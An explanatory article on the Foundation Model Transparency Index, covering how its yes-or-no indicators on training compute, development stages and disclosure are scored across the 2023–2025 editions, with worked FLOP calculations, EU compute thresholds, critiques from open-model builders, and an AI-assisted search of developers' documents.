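# Transparency indices for frontier AI developers: what they ask about compute, development stages and allocation, and how they grade the answers

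## What a transparency index measures

A transparency index is a published scorecard of how much AI companies tell the public about their models. The longest-running one is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities have issued in three editions since October 2023. A foundation model is an AI model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The researchers score each company that builds these models (a developer) from 0 to 100, based on one flagship model.

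The score covers topics from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. Developers score lowest on what goes into a model (data, computing power, methods and money). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, reports an average of 9.2 points out of 34 for that part.

### How yes-or-no questions become a score

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) borrows its method from the social sciences. To build a composite index, researchers break something too broad to measure directly, such as living standards or corruption, into many small, checkable items and combine the results into one number. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries this way.

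Each small item in the Index is an indicator, which is a question with a written criterion. The criterion includes a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good enough answer. Scorers award 1 if the developer's disclosure meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The developer's score is the sum across all 100 indicators.

Suppose an index had only three indicators, and three imaginary developers called Ash, Birch and Cedar.

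| Indicator | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names whoever supplied the computing power | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| States how much computation produced the model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists the stages by which it made the model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Birch and Cedar tie, although only Birch has published the number that a regulator would most like to see. Every point counts the same, however hard the information was to disclose. This is also true of the real Index. In the 2025 edition, nine of the 13 developers named their compute provider, which Wan and colleagues consider especially easy to disclose, while only IBM and Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, said how much computation went into their models. Topics with more questions also count for more. Nine of the 100 indicators concern compute and twelve concern how developers acquire data, so a developer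 that is open only about data can outscore one that is open only about compute.

A single score is easier to read than a hundred separate ones. But the OECD, which publishes composite indexes itself, warns that users often misread them because they cannot see how the makers arrived at the total. The Index publishes its indicators, its scores and the reasons for them, so a reader who cares only about compute can ignore the total and look up the nine answers on it.

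Some indices grade developers by counting the indicators they satisfy. For some others, a panel of experts reads the evidence on each developer and awards letter grades. When the law prescribes a form, the regulator checks whether the developer has supplied each required item.

### Transparency, openness and safety

Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to, at least, the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer can offer either transparency or openness without the other. Writer keeps its weights private and scored 72. DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese developers that release their weights, scored 32 and 26 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page. Openness and transparency still go together to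 some extent, since the five open developers outscored the eight closed ones on average.

A researcher who downloads a model can count its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but cannot tell from the weights alone how much text the developer trained it on, how many versions the developer discarded, or how much the whole effort cost.

The definition covers only information made public, so a developer gets no credit for figures it gives to a regulator in confidence or to a customer under contract. Some AI researchers also use "transparency" to mean explaining why a model gave a particular output, but Bommasani and colleagues exclude that meaning.

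A high transparency score means that outsiders have more to examine, not that the developer's models are safe. One indicator is whether the developer tested the model for risks before release and published the results when it released the model. Alarming results would earn the same point as reassuring ones. Likewise, a developer earns the point for carbon emissions by stating the amount, however large. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency "does not equate to responsibility", because without public pressure or government scrutiny, organisations often continue bad practices that everyone can see. They also warn that companies can game disclosure by publishing material that earns credit but is of little use.

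### One model, from first experiments to release

Most of the terms in the compute questions describe stages in building a model, so they are easier to understand through an example. Birch, the imaginary developer from the table, sets out to build a language model with 8 billion parameters.

Birch's engineers begin with experiments, training dozens of small models to find good settings and a good mixture of data. They also start one full-sized run, but abandon the run after several days when they discover a fault in the data. All this work uses 1,000 specialised processors for 360 hours. The usual unit for such effort is the chip-hour, and multiplying the number of processors by the hours each one ran gives 360,000 chip-hours.

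Birch then pretrains a new model on 12 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), adjusting the model's parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. In supervised fine-tuning, Birch trains the model further on example answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Each of these steps is a development stage, and a stage's training objective is what the developer optimises the model to do in that stage, such as predicting the next token. Finally, Birch tests the model, without changing it, and releases it.

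| Step | Chip-hours | Part of the final training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and the abandoned run | 360,000 | No |
| Pretraining | 320,000 | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,000 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 18,000 | Yes |

The final training run is the computation that produced the released model, excluding experiments and discarded runs. For Birch, it took 340,000 of 700,000 chip-hours, a little under half. Usage of the term varies somewhat. In the cost figures it gave to the Index, IBM lists its "final pre-training run" separately from everything that came after, so a published figure for a "final run" may not cover every training stage.

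Chip-hours have an obvious weakness as a measure, because a new processor does far more in an hour than an old one. The common currency is therefore the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. (Makers of processors quote speed in FLOP per second, which is a rate; training compute is a total.)

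There are two usual ways to work it out, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each. "General-purpose AI model" is the EU's legal term for roughly what researchers call a foundation model. The hardware method is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip, and U the fraction of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. Suppose Birch uses Nvidia's H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieves half of it. Its pretraining then took 1,000 × (320 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5, or about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission makes the same assumptions about speed and utilisation for a real model that it does not name, and turns 370,000 chip-hours into 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

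The other method starts from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For Birch, 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) is 5.76 × 10^23. Real figures rarely agree so neatly, and the Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent.

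The two later stages add fewer FLOP than their chip-hours suggest. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because they spend much of their time producing text one token at a time. If Birch achieves a quarter of peak speed in reinforcement learning and half in fine-tuning, the whole final training run comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Converting chip-hours to FLOP therefore requires knowing or guessing the utilisation.

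The European Commission lets developers leave out computation, such as the 360,000 chip-hours of experiments, that improved the model only through lessons people learned from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, also recommends leaving out discarded versions in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. These exclusions seem reasonable for judging what a finished model can do, but they make the resulting figure a poor guide to what a developer spends. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that final training runs took up only a minority of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Index has one indicator for the final training run and another for the total including experiments, so a developer can satisfy the first without disclosing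 the total.

### Who wants these facts, and why

Regulators want to know training compute because their rules depend on it. In the EU, a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose, with duties for its developer, if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, and the duties grow. Birch's model exceeds the lower threshold, but its training compute is only about one-seventeenth of the upper one. The European Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based directly on capabilities once the methods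 for measuring them mature.

None of this requires publication, since a developer can report to the authorities in private. But publication lets outsiders check which models should be above the threshold.

Business customers have a more practical interest. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, and may have legal duties of its own that it cannot meet without knowing how the model works and where it fails. It may even need to know the training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Birch's model that threshold is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which a customer can calculate only if Birch has published its total. Customer demand may be one reason why the developers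 that sell mainly to businesses do better in the Index, but the evidence is weak. There are only four such developers, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39, slightly below the average for all 13.

Researchers can use the disclosed facts to interpret results and to work out what the developer did not state. Epoch AI gives a worked example for an early language model whose makers published its architecture. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 operations for each token that passes through the model once. Multiplying by three includes the corrections made during training, and multiplying again by 25,000 tokens per batch and 300,000 batches gives about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The same arithmetic works for a model whose makers give no total, but only if they have published the layer sizes and the length of training, which many developers have stopped doing. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted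 the model's size, hardware and training compute. Wan and colleagues find that developers are now most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most computation to train.

If each of Birch's chips, with its share of cooling and networking, draws one kilowatt, the final training run uses 340,000 kilowatt-hours of energy and the experiments use slightly more. The carbon emissions depend on how the local grid generates its electricity, so a reader also needs to know where the chips are. Ten of the 13 developers in the 2025 edition disclosed none of the key environmental information. Some companies instead publish the footprint of an average chatbot exchange, but this figure leaves out training and can't be converted into a total without the number of exchanges.

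Developers often argue that such details are trade secrets or would be dangerous to publish, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that companies need some protection from competitors to keep innovating. The argument is surely stronger for a detailed training recipe than for a single FLOP figure, which would show a rival the scale of a project but not how to repeat it. IBM and Writer satisfied all nine compute indicators in 2025, so disclosure on this scale is at least possible for a commercial developer. However, neither company was competing to build the largest models, so we cannot infer from their example how much the same disclosure would harm OpenAI or Google.

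## 2023 and 2024: the first hundred questions

Bommasani and colleagues sorted the 100 indicators in the first edition of the Index, from October 2023, into three domains. The 32 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model: data (10 indicators), the people who write or label data (7), outsiders' access to the data (2), compute (7), methods (4), and the handling of private and copyrighted material (2). The 33 model indicators cover the finished model, including its size, abilities and risks. The 35 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as where the developer offers the model, what users may do with it and whom it affects.

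The researchers picked ten companies and the model they judged most prominent or capable from each. They chose GPT-4 for OpenAI, PaLM 2 for Google, Claude 2 for Anthropic, Llama 2 for Meta and Titan Text for Amazon. The other five companies were three language-model start-ups (Cohere, AI21 Labs and Inflection), Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. For Hugging Face they scored BLOOMZ, a language model from BigScience, a year-long research collaboration that the company led.

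The 2023 index counted only what each developer had itself made public by 15 September. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 85 per cent of the 1,000 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. To earn a point, a developer had to state the fact explicitly or point to a document that did. An explicit statement that the developer did not do something generally earned the point too, and the researchers usually gave the full point when a disclosure seemed worth half.

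Each company then had two weeks to contest its scores, citing only material that was public by the cut-off date. All ten replied. Eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each, raising their totals by an average of 1.25 points.

### The questions on compute and methods

Eleven upstream indicators concern compute and methods. The paper's appendix gives a scoring note for each.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Who met it in 2023 |
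|---|---|---|
| Compute usage | Total operations in FLOP, to one significant figure, making clear what the total includes | Nobody |
| Development duration | Weeks, days or hours, to one significant figure, making clear what the period covers | Meta, Stability AI |
| Compute hardware | Type of chip and number of chips, to one significant figure, for this particular model | Hugging Face, Stability AI |
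| Hardware owner | Name of the owner, such as the developer itself or a cloud provider | Cohere, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI |
| Energy usage | Usually megawatt-hours, to one significant figure | Meta |
| Carbon emissions | Usually tons of carbon dioxide, to one significant figure | Meta, Stability AI |
| Broader environmental impact | A meaningful discussion, even if incomplete, of matters such as cooling water or metals | Nobody |
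| Model stages | A clear and complete description of every step that substantially changed the model | Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI |
| Model objectives | For each stage, its purpose, its mathematical objective, or test results from before and after | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI |
| Core frameworks | A meaningful list, even if incomplete, of the main software frameworks | Google, Hugging Face, Stability AI |
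| Additional dependencies | Anything else the model required besides data, compute and code, or a statement that it required nothing | Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Stability AI |

One significant figure is a loose standard. Birch, the imaginary developer with a final training run of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, could have published "6 × 10^23" and earned the point. A published "1 × 10^23" could stand for anything from 0.95 × 10^23 to just under 1.5 × 10^23.

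The note on compute usage also let the developer decide what to count. Birch could have reported the final training run alone or included its experiments and the abandoned run, as long as it said which. Two developers could therefore both have earned the point with figures that were not directly comparable.

Even so, none of the ten developers earned it. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised that nobody stated the total in FLOP, since several developers had published enough for an outsider to estimate it or put an upper limit on it. A zero on this indicator means that the developer had not stated the total, even if outsiders could estimate it.

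Under the note on the hardware indicator, a developer got no credit for naming the chips it generally used instead of those used for the model being scored, or for naming the right chips without saying how many. Meta, for instance, met the indicators on duration, energy and emissions but missed the hardware one.

The notes on methods were much less strict. A developer could satisfy the indicator on training objectives by giving the intent of a stage, such as making the model less harmful, without saying what the training procedure rewarded. This may explain how OpenAI earned the points for both stages and objectives even though it declined to describe the training method in its GPT-4 report. A point for methods in 2023 shows that the developer outlined its process but gives little information about how the process worked.

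### A low average and an argument from precedent

The average score was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 and Amazon last with 12. Developers did worst on the upstream indicators, meeting 22.5 per cent of them on average, compared with 43 per cent of the model indicators and 45 per cent of the downstream ones. AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon met no upstream indicators. Together, the ten developers earned 17 per cent of the available points on compute and 48 per cent on methods.

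The three companies that had released their models' weights (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) earned 53 per cent of the upstream points, compared with 9 per cent for the other seven. The two groups were close on the downstream indicators, at 49 and 43 per cent.

At least one developer met 82 of the 100 indicators, and more than one met 71. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that most of these disclosures are feasible and unlikely to do a company serious commercial harm, because some competitor already makes them. This argument is convincing for an indicator like hardware owner, which five quite different companies satisfied, but less so for the 11 indicators that only one developer met. For example, only Hugging Face listed its data sources and said who employed the people working on the data and where they were. But its model, BLOOMZ, came from an open research project in which volunteers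 supplied data, and a company guarding a commercial dataset is in a different position. The argument also did not apply to compute usage, the figure regulators most wanted, because no developer met that indicator in 2023.

### The case that the Index was unfair to open models

The most detailed criticism came within days from people who build open models. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than how transparent a model is. Their text also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source research group. They disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had.

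BLOOMZ is a set of files that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face does not operate it as a service and cannot see who uses it or for what. EleutherAI counts more than ten indicators that make no sense for such a model, including the share of applications in each market sector and the number of people affected. To answer them, Hugging Face would have had to monitor its users secretly, which EleutherAI says would be a breach of trust and probably impossible. BLOOMZ still scored zero on these indicators. EleutherAI also believes the researchers wrongly withheld at least seven more points because BLOOMZ's rules for users are in a licence instead of corporate terms of service.

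By the critics' count, releasing a model's weights and training data, which many machine-learning researchers regard as central to transparency, was worth only three points out of 100. The Index's researchers disputed this in private correspondence, which EleutherAI quotes, saying that a developer that releases weights scores on six indicators, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics then found that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret, had earned five of the six points. The researchers' reply is accurate but does not address the objection, because only one of the six points depends on releasing the weights.

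The critics also alleged errors. The researchers had marked BLOOMZ as not naming the owner of its hardware, but according to EleutherAI, the BLOOMZ paper names the owner and the model's main documentation links to that paper at the start. The critics rescored BLOOMZ at 85, against the Index's 53. They have an interest in the result, and their score depends on which questions they think should apply, so it is better evidence of the size of the disagreement than of the right score. But their complaint about the search is hard to dismiss, because a search can miss a document and that error always lowers the score.

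The critics thought BLOOMZ was an odd choice of flagship. It is a modified version of BLOOM, which BigScience built to demonstrate transparent development. The Index's researchers praise a separate study of BLOOM's environmental footprint as an excellent example, but BLOOMZ scored no points for energy or emissions. Bommasani and colleagues explain that BigScience had not updated the earlier documentation to cover the extra work of turning BLOOM into BLOOMZ. That reading of the criterion is defensible, but it also shows how much a developer's score can depend on which of its models the researchers pick.

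EleutherAI also objects that some indicators overlap. One covers whether outsiders can query the training data and another whether they can obtain it directly, although anyone who has the data can also query it. Three others cover whether the developer describes a model's limitations, whether it demonstrates them, and whether third parties can evaluate them. EleutherAI sees each group as a single question with several levels of answer, and argues that splitting it gives the topic extra weight that nobody has justified.

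The compute indicators overlap too, in a way the critics did not discuss. Energy, emissions and FLOP all depend on which chips were used and how long they ran. A developer that kept good records of a training run could therefore answer most of the seven questions from the same log, and a developer that publishes nothing about the run misses most of the seven points. The 2023 scores fit this pattern, with Meta and Stability AI each meeting four of the seven indicators and no other developer meeting more than one.

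EleutherAI added that a developer renting chips from a cloud provider may never learn how much energy they used, so the questions on energy and carbon quietly penalise smaller firms. The 2023 edition had no way to tell such a developer from one that knew the number and kept it back, since both scored zero. The researchers later met this case themselves. During the 2024 edition a few developers explained that they lacked a fact because an outside party held it, and energy data from compute providers was one example. (The 2025 edition has a rule for statements of unavailable information.)

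Finally, the critics predicted that companies would treat the Index as a game that any of them could win by hiring staff to write documentation for each item. They also worried that regulators would adopt its view of transparency. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition did influence lawmaking, contributing to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and to a transparency bill in the US Congress.

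The index's researchers replied that a developer could earn a point on an inapplicable question by disclosing, for example, that it does not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might ask about. The index's researchers have kept the requirement. The next edition's paper explains that if scorers credit only explicit statements, anyone can repeat the scoring and get the same result. That is useful, but a developer that makes no such statement still gets a zero on questions that do not apply to it. Several companies asked for a "not applicable" option in 2024, but the yes-or-no scoring ruled it out.

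### In 2024 the companies wrote the answers

The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, May 2024), kept all 100 indicators and the same thresholds. Instead of searching for the answers themselves, the researchers asked 19 companies to submit a report addressing each indicator, and 14 agreed. Six of these were new to the index: Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer. Cohere and Inflection, which had both scored below average in 2023, declined.

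The researchers gave three practical reasons for moving to company-prepared reports. Companies know their own documents, so they should not overlook anything; a direct answer is easier to score than a passage that happens to be relevant; and the researchers have less work to do. The change also removed the kind of search error the BLOOMZ critics complained about.

This also changed the appeals. In 2023 a company could cite only information that was already public. In 2024 the companies submitted their reports in February, received their scores in April, and then discussed them with the researchers by email and video call for several weeks. If an answer fell short of the criterion, the company could add information to earn the point. The researchers then published the final reports with each company's approval, so information that was internal in January could be public and earn a point by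 May.

Companies now also chose their own flagship models. The researchers told them to consider the resources spent on each model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Bommasani and colleagues admit they could not check these choices, and that a company might put forward its best-documented model instead of its most important one.

The average score rose to 58 and the top score to 85. BigCode, a collaboration between Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, scored highest for StarCoder, a model for writing computer code. It met all 32 upstream indicators, while Adept, the lowest scorer with 33, met one. Of the 100 indicators, 96 were now met by at least one developer.

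Scores on compute improved more than those on any other topic, from 17 to 51 per cent of the available points. Six companies disclosed new information about their compute usage, the question all ten developers had failed in 2023. Four gave new information on development duration, four on energy, three on hardware, three on who owned the hardware and two on carbon emissions.

The company Writer published the most complete set of numbers that the paper reproduces. It had trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days on its own cluster. It reported using 910,000 chip-hours, 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP and 812 megawatt-hours of energy, with emissions equivalent to 207 tons of carbon dioxide. AI21 Labs reported 200 to 300 tons for Jurassic-2.

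Writer disclosed enough figures for a reader to check them against one another, and they are not quite consistent. Running 1,024 chips for 74 days comes to about 1.82 million chip-hours, twice the stated total of 910,000. The stated total is probably too low. Having only half the chips running at any one time could explain the difference, but to perform 8.2 × 10^23 operations in 910,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to average about 250 trillion operations per second, or 80 per cent of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. That is far above the 50 per cent that the European Commission assumes in its worked example. Over 1.82 million chip-hours, the average would be about 40 per cent of peak, which is more plausible. The scoring notes specify how precise each figure must be but include no check that the figures are consistent.

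The companies also told the researchers why they had left other questions unanswered. Some cited legal exposure, mainly over data, or trade secrets about the model. Others did not have the information and would have found it costly to produce. Large companies might have to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing anything. The same score of zero could therefore reflect a decision to withhold information, a gap in the company's records or a slow approval process.

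### How much of the rise was a change in behaviour?

The 21-point rise in the average score over about half a year may overstate how much more open developers became. A developer's score could rise because it had published new information, because it pointed the researchers to something they had missed, or because the researchers were now scoring a different model. The average could also rise because different companies took part.

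Bommasani and colleagues marked every answer that was not public when the 2024 process began, so we can roughly separate the effect of new disclosure from other changes. The average developer disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, but this added only 14.2 points to its score because some of the information fell short of the criterion. Without those points, the average would have been about 44. New disclosure therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise in the average score from 2023 to 2024. The remaining seven points or so came from some mixture of better reporting of public facts, newer models and a different set of companies.

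The researchers scored the same AI21 Labs model, Jurassic-2, in both years, and its score rose from 25 to 75. New information accounted for roughly half of the 75 points, so about 37 came from facts that were already public at the start of 2024. That is about 12 more than the researchers had credited a few months earlier. AI21 Labs may have published some of this extra information in the meantime, but the researchers' first search probably missed some of it.

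A comparison of the eight developers in both editions shows how unevenly the gains on compute fell.

| Developer | Model in 2023 | Model in 2024 | Change in compute indicators met (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jurassic-2 | +6 |
| Hugging Face and partners | BLOOMZ | StarCoder | +6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 | +1 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 2 | +1 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Titan Text Express | 0 |
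| Google | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Video Diffusion | −1 |

Two developers account for 12 of the 14 compute points gained, and one of them had switched to a different model from a different collaboration. Amazon, Google and OpenAI gained none, although each had submitted a report and had weeks to add to it. The rest of the rise from 17 to 51 per cent came from the change in line-up, because the new developers did better on compute than the returning ones had in 2023, and Cohere and Inflection, with one compute point between them, had left.

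Developers earned some points by stating that they had nothing to disclose. OpenAI's total rose by one point after it clarified that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and implied that it could not detect GPT-4's output. This was the only change in its disclosures. The average score on data labour rose from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because more developers declared that they had used no outside workers. Among the 11 developers that made no such declaration, the average was 36 per cent. These statements are useful because readers no longer have to guess whether a developer has nothing to disclose or is declining to disclose it. But a company can gain these points without changing its practices.

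The researchers also looked for signs that being scored once had made companies more open the second time. They based this on an earlier audit of face-recognition systems, in which companies with bad public results reduced their error gaps within about a year, while newly audited companies still had large ones. The Index shows no comparable difference, with the eight returning developers averaging about 58.5 and the six newcomers 57.5. Newcomers could read the published criteria and the 2023 results, and three of the six released their models' weights, which tends to go with higher scores. Still, if public embarrassment had driven most of the improvement, the returning companies should have been further ahead. The small gap suggests that much of the improvement came from inviting developers to fill in a detailed form and giving them a second chance to improve their answers.

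The new disclosures still gave the public information it had lacked before 2024, including Writer's training compute and AI21 Labs' carbon emissions. Some companies also changed their ordinary documentation: AI21 Labs published its first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) for Jurassic-2, and Stability AI substantially revised its own. According to Wan and colleagues, companies also set up internal processes for preparing these reports. But most of the facts concerned existing models, and the companies released them in answer to a direct request. A developer publishing the same figures for its next model without being asked would be stronger evidence of changed conduct, but the two editions were only half a year apart, which was too short a time to provide it.

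## How the 2025 edition grades answers, refusals and gaps

The third edition, from December 2025, changed how missing information is graded. A developer that lacks a fact can now earn the point by explaining what it does not know and who holds the information. The edition also rewrote most of the questions and made several of them stricter. A point in 2025 can therefore mean something different from a point in 2024, and readers often have to check the notes and the developer's answer to see what it means.

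### What counts as an answer

Each indicator still has the same four parts. The table paraphrases one indicator from Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which sets out IBM's answers and scores. (Stanford CRFM is the university centre that runs the Index.)

| Part | Content for this indicator |
|---|---|
| Name | Data laborer practices |
| Definition | For the five largest sources of human-generated data, how much the workers earn, where they are, and what protections they have |
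| Notes | For each source: pay in dollars or local currency, any country with at least 25 per cent of the workers, and a description of the protections. A developer that says it is not aware of these practices also earns the point |
| Example | An in-house team in the US on $20 an hour, and a vendor whose workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month and have protections when they handle toxic material |

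IBM earned this point by stating that it had acquired no new human-generated data, so it had no wages, countries or protections to report for such workers. A developer that relies on thousands of data workers could also get a 1 in the results, either by publishing their pay or by saying that it does not know what its suppliers pay them.

An indicator's name can also be misleading. "Data replicability" concerns whether an outsider could rebuild the training data from the developer's description. To earn the point, a developer must list the public and third-party datasets it used and say where to get them. IBM trained partly on datasets it built itself and has not released, so outsiders could not rebuild the whole collection. It still earned the point because the scorers require nothing for internally developed data.

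In 2025 the researchers put example answers in the reporting template for the first time. Wan and colleagues think this is why the answers became more uniform, and they note that almost all of IBM's follow the format of the examples. Uniform answers are easier to compare, but developers can also see from the examples how little they can write. IBM received credit for describing what it does after pretraining to reduce risks in one sentence, which said that it addresses safety during supervised fine-tuning.

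In the published reports, the words "Not disclosed" appear under IBM's answers even where the answer earned the point, so readers can ignore them. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company's report from the previous edition, has the same words in the justification field beside a score of 1. The words probably mark a field that somebody left empty.

### Where the bar went up

In earlier editions, developers earned points for answers that contained almost no information. Wan and colleagues give the example of a developer describing its language model as capable of "text generation". A developer must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model for after pretraining. Seven of the 13 developers did. The others tended to list what their models do well, without saying whether they had trained for it.

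The 2025 edition also tightened the meaning of "reproducible". A developer that claims outsiders can repeat its tests must now provide open-source code and prompts that produce its results, although these need not be the ones it uses internally. Twelve developers published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM met the new standard for those tests. IBM did so by pointing to a public tool that runs common tests, which was fairly generous scoring because IBM's answer does not give the settings it used. Only IBM met the standard for risk tests, and no developer met it for tests of how well safety measures work.

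The questions became easier in one respect. Companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, and after talking to them the researchers asked for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. They were lenient about how a developer ranked its sources. IBM named only four companies from which it licenses data, which counted as a full answer because it has no others.

The "top-5" rule works well when a few sources dominate. If Birch, the imaginary developer, licensed 90 per cent of its material from five publishers, naming them would show readers where most of it came from. If it licensed equal amounts from 200 publishers, the top five would cover only 2.5 per cent. The notes do not require developers to state what share their top five sources make up, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

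A partial disclosure earns either the whole point or nothing, depending on the indicator. For basic model properties, a developer must disclose the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture, and four of the five earn nothing. For capability tests, clear but incomplete results earn the point. For risk tests, a developer needs results on most of the risks it has named. The scorers are also sometimes lenient. The indicator on outside contractors who test for risks requires the number of contractors of each kind. IBM gave two names instead, and the scorers accepted them because readers could count them.

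The scorers were also flexible about which model an answer described. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but IBM's risk results and energy figure are for Granite 3.0, and its speed test used Granite 3.1. IBM explains that a change after the decimal point can mean new fine-tuning or more training, so the earlier figures may leave out some of the work that went into the flagship. The researchers seem to have applied a looser standard to IBM than they did in 2023, when they refused BLOOMZ credit for energy figures that covered only BLOOM, the model it came from.

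### Searching for answers that nobody submitted

Seven developers submitted company-prepared reports in 2025: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers returned to the 2023 method, compiling team-prepared reports from public documents. The BLOOMZ critics had complained that this kind of search misses information. This time the researchers ran a second search with an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, and compared the results.

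For each indicator, the agent received the definition, notes and example. It ran up to ten web searches, restricted to the developer's own sites, and read the PDFs it found. It returned its evidence, a list of what was missing, and a proposed score with reasons. The researchers used the evidence but decided every published score themselves. They also compared the agent's findings with their own, indicator by indicator. The table totals the results that Wan and colleagues give for the six developers, covering 600 pairs of developer and indicator.

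| Part of the Index | Pairs where the agent missed information the team found | Pairs where the agent found additional information |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 17 | 3 |
| Model | 15 | 23 |
| Downstream | 16 | 52 |
| Total | 48 | 78 |

In 78 of the 600 pairs (13 per cent), the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed, which supports the critics' point about human searches. Most of it concerned what happens after release, where information is spread across policy pages and help sites. The agent did badly on data and compute. Wan and colleagues think this is because those facts tend to be deep inside a few long technical documents.

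In the upstream row, a second search by the agent added information for only three pairs, which suggests that the low scores on compute and data are not just the result of a poor search. This is only weak evidence, because the agent also missed 17 things that people had found. It also returned long passages that looked relevant but were not. Sorting these out took expert knowledge, so the agent helped the human searchers but could not replace them. The agent ran on Claude, Anthropic's own model, but its results for Anthropic were close to its averages for all six developers. It missed information on nine Anthropic indicators and added some on 13, compared with averages of eight and 13.

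### Two scorers, then a round of replies

Two members of the team independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of developer and indicator. They agreed on 1,162 (89.4 per cent) and settled the other 138 by discussion. The researchers then sent scored reports to all 13 developers, including the six that had not submitted anything. Each developer had a week to send a first response, and many then exchanged emails and held video calls with the researchers. Anthropic and DeepSeek, which had not written reports, took part at this stage.

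On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to 18.9 answers and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points. A few score changes came from the researchers making their scoring consistent across companies. As in 2024, companies could supply missing information at this stage, so the final scores partly reflect how much effort each company put into the exchange.

The 89.4 per cent figure flatters the scorers a little. Most answers earned a zero at first, and two people who both give mostly zeros will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this:

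κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Wan and colleagues do not report it, but their figures allow an estimate. The final average was 40.69 points, so subtracting the 9.71-point rise leaves about 31 per cent of points awarded initially. Assume that each scorer awarded points at that rate. By chance, both would award the point in 0.31² of cases and both would withhold it in 0.69² of cases. That adds up to about 57 per cent, so

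κ = (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.75

This is good agreement by the usual standards. The weak part of the estimate is the assumption about each scorer's rate, which the paper does not give. The 9.71 average probably covers only the seven companies that submitted reports. Scores change by whole points, and 68 points divided among seven companies gives 9.71, while no whole number of points divided among all 13 does. If the other six gained nothing, the initial rate would be nearer 35 per cent, and kappa would hardly change, at about 0.77.

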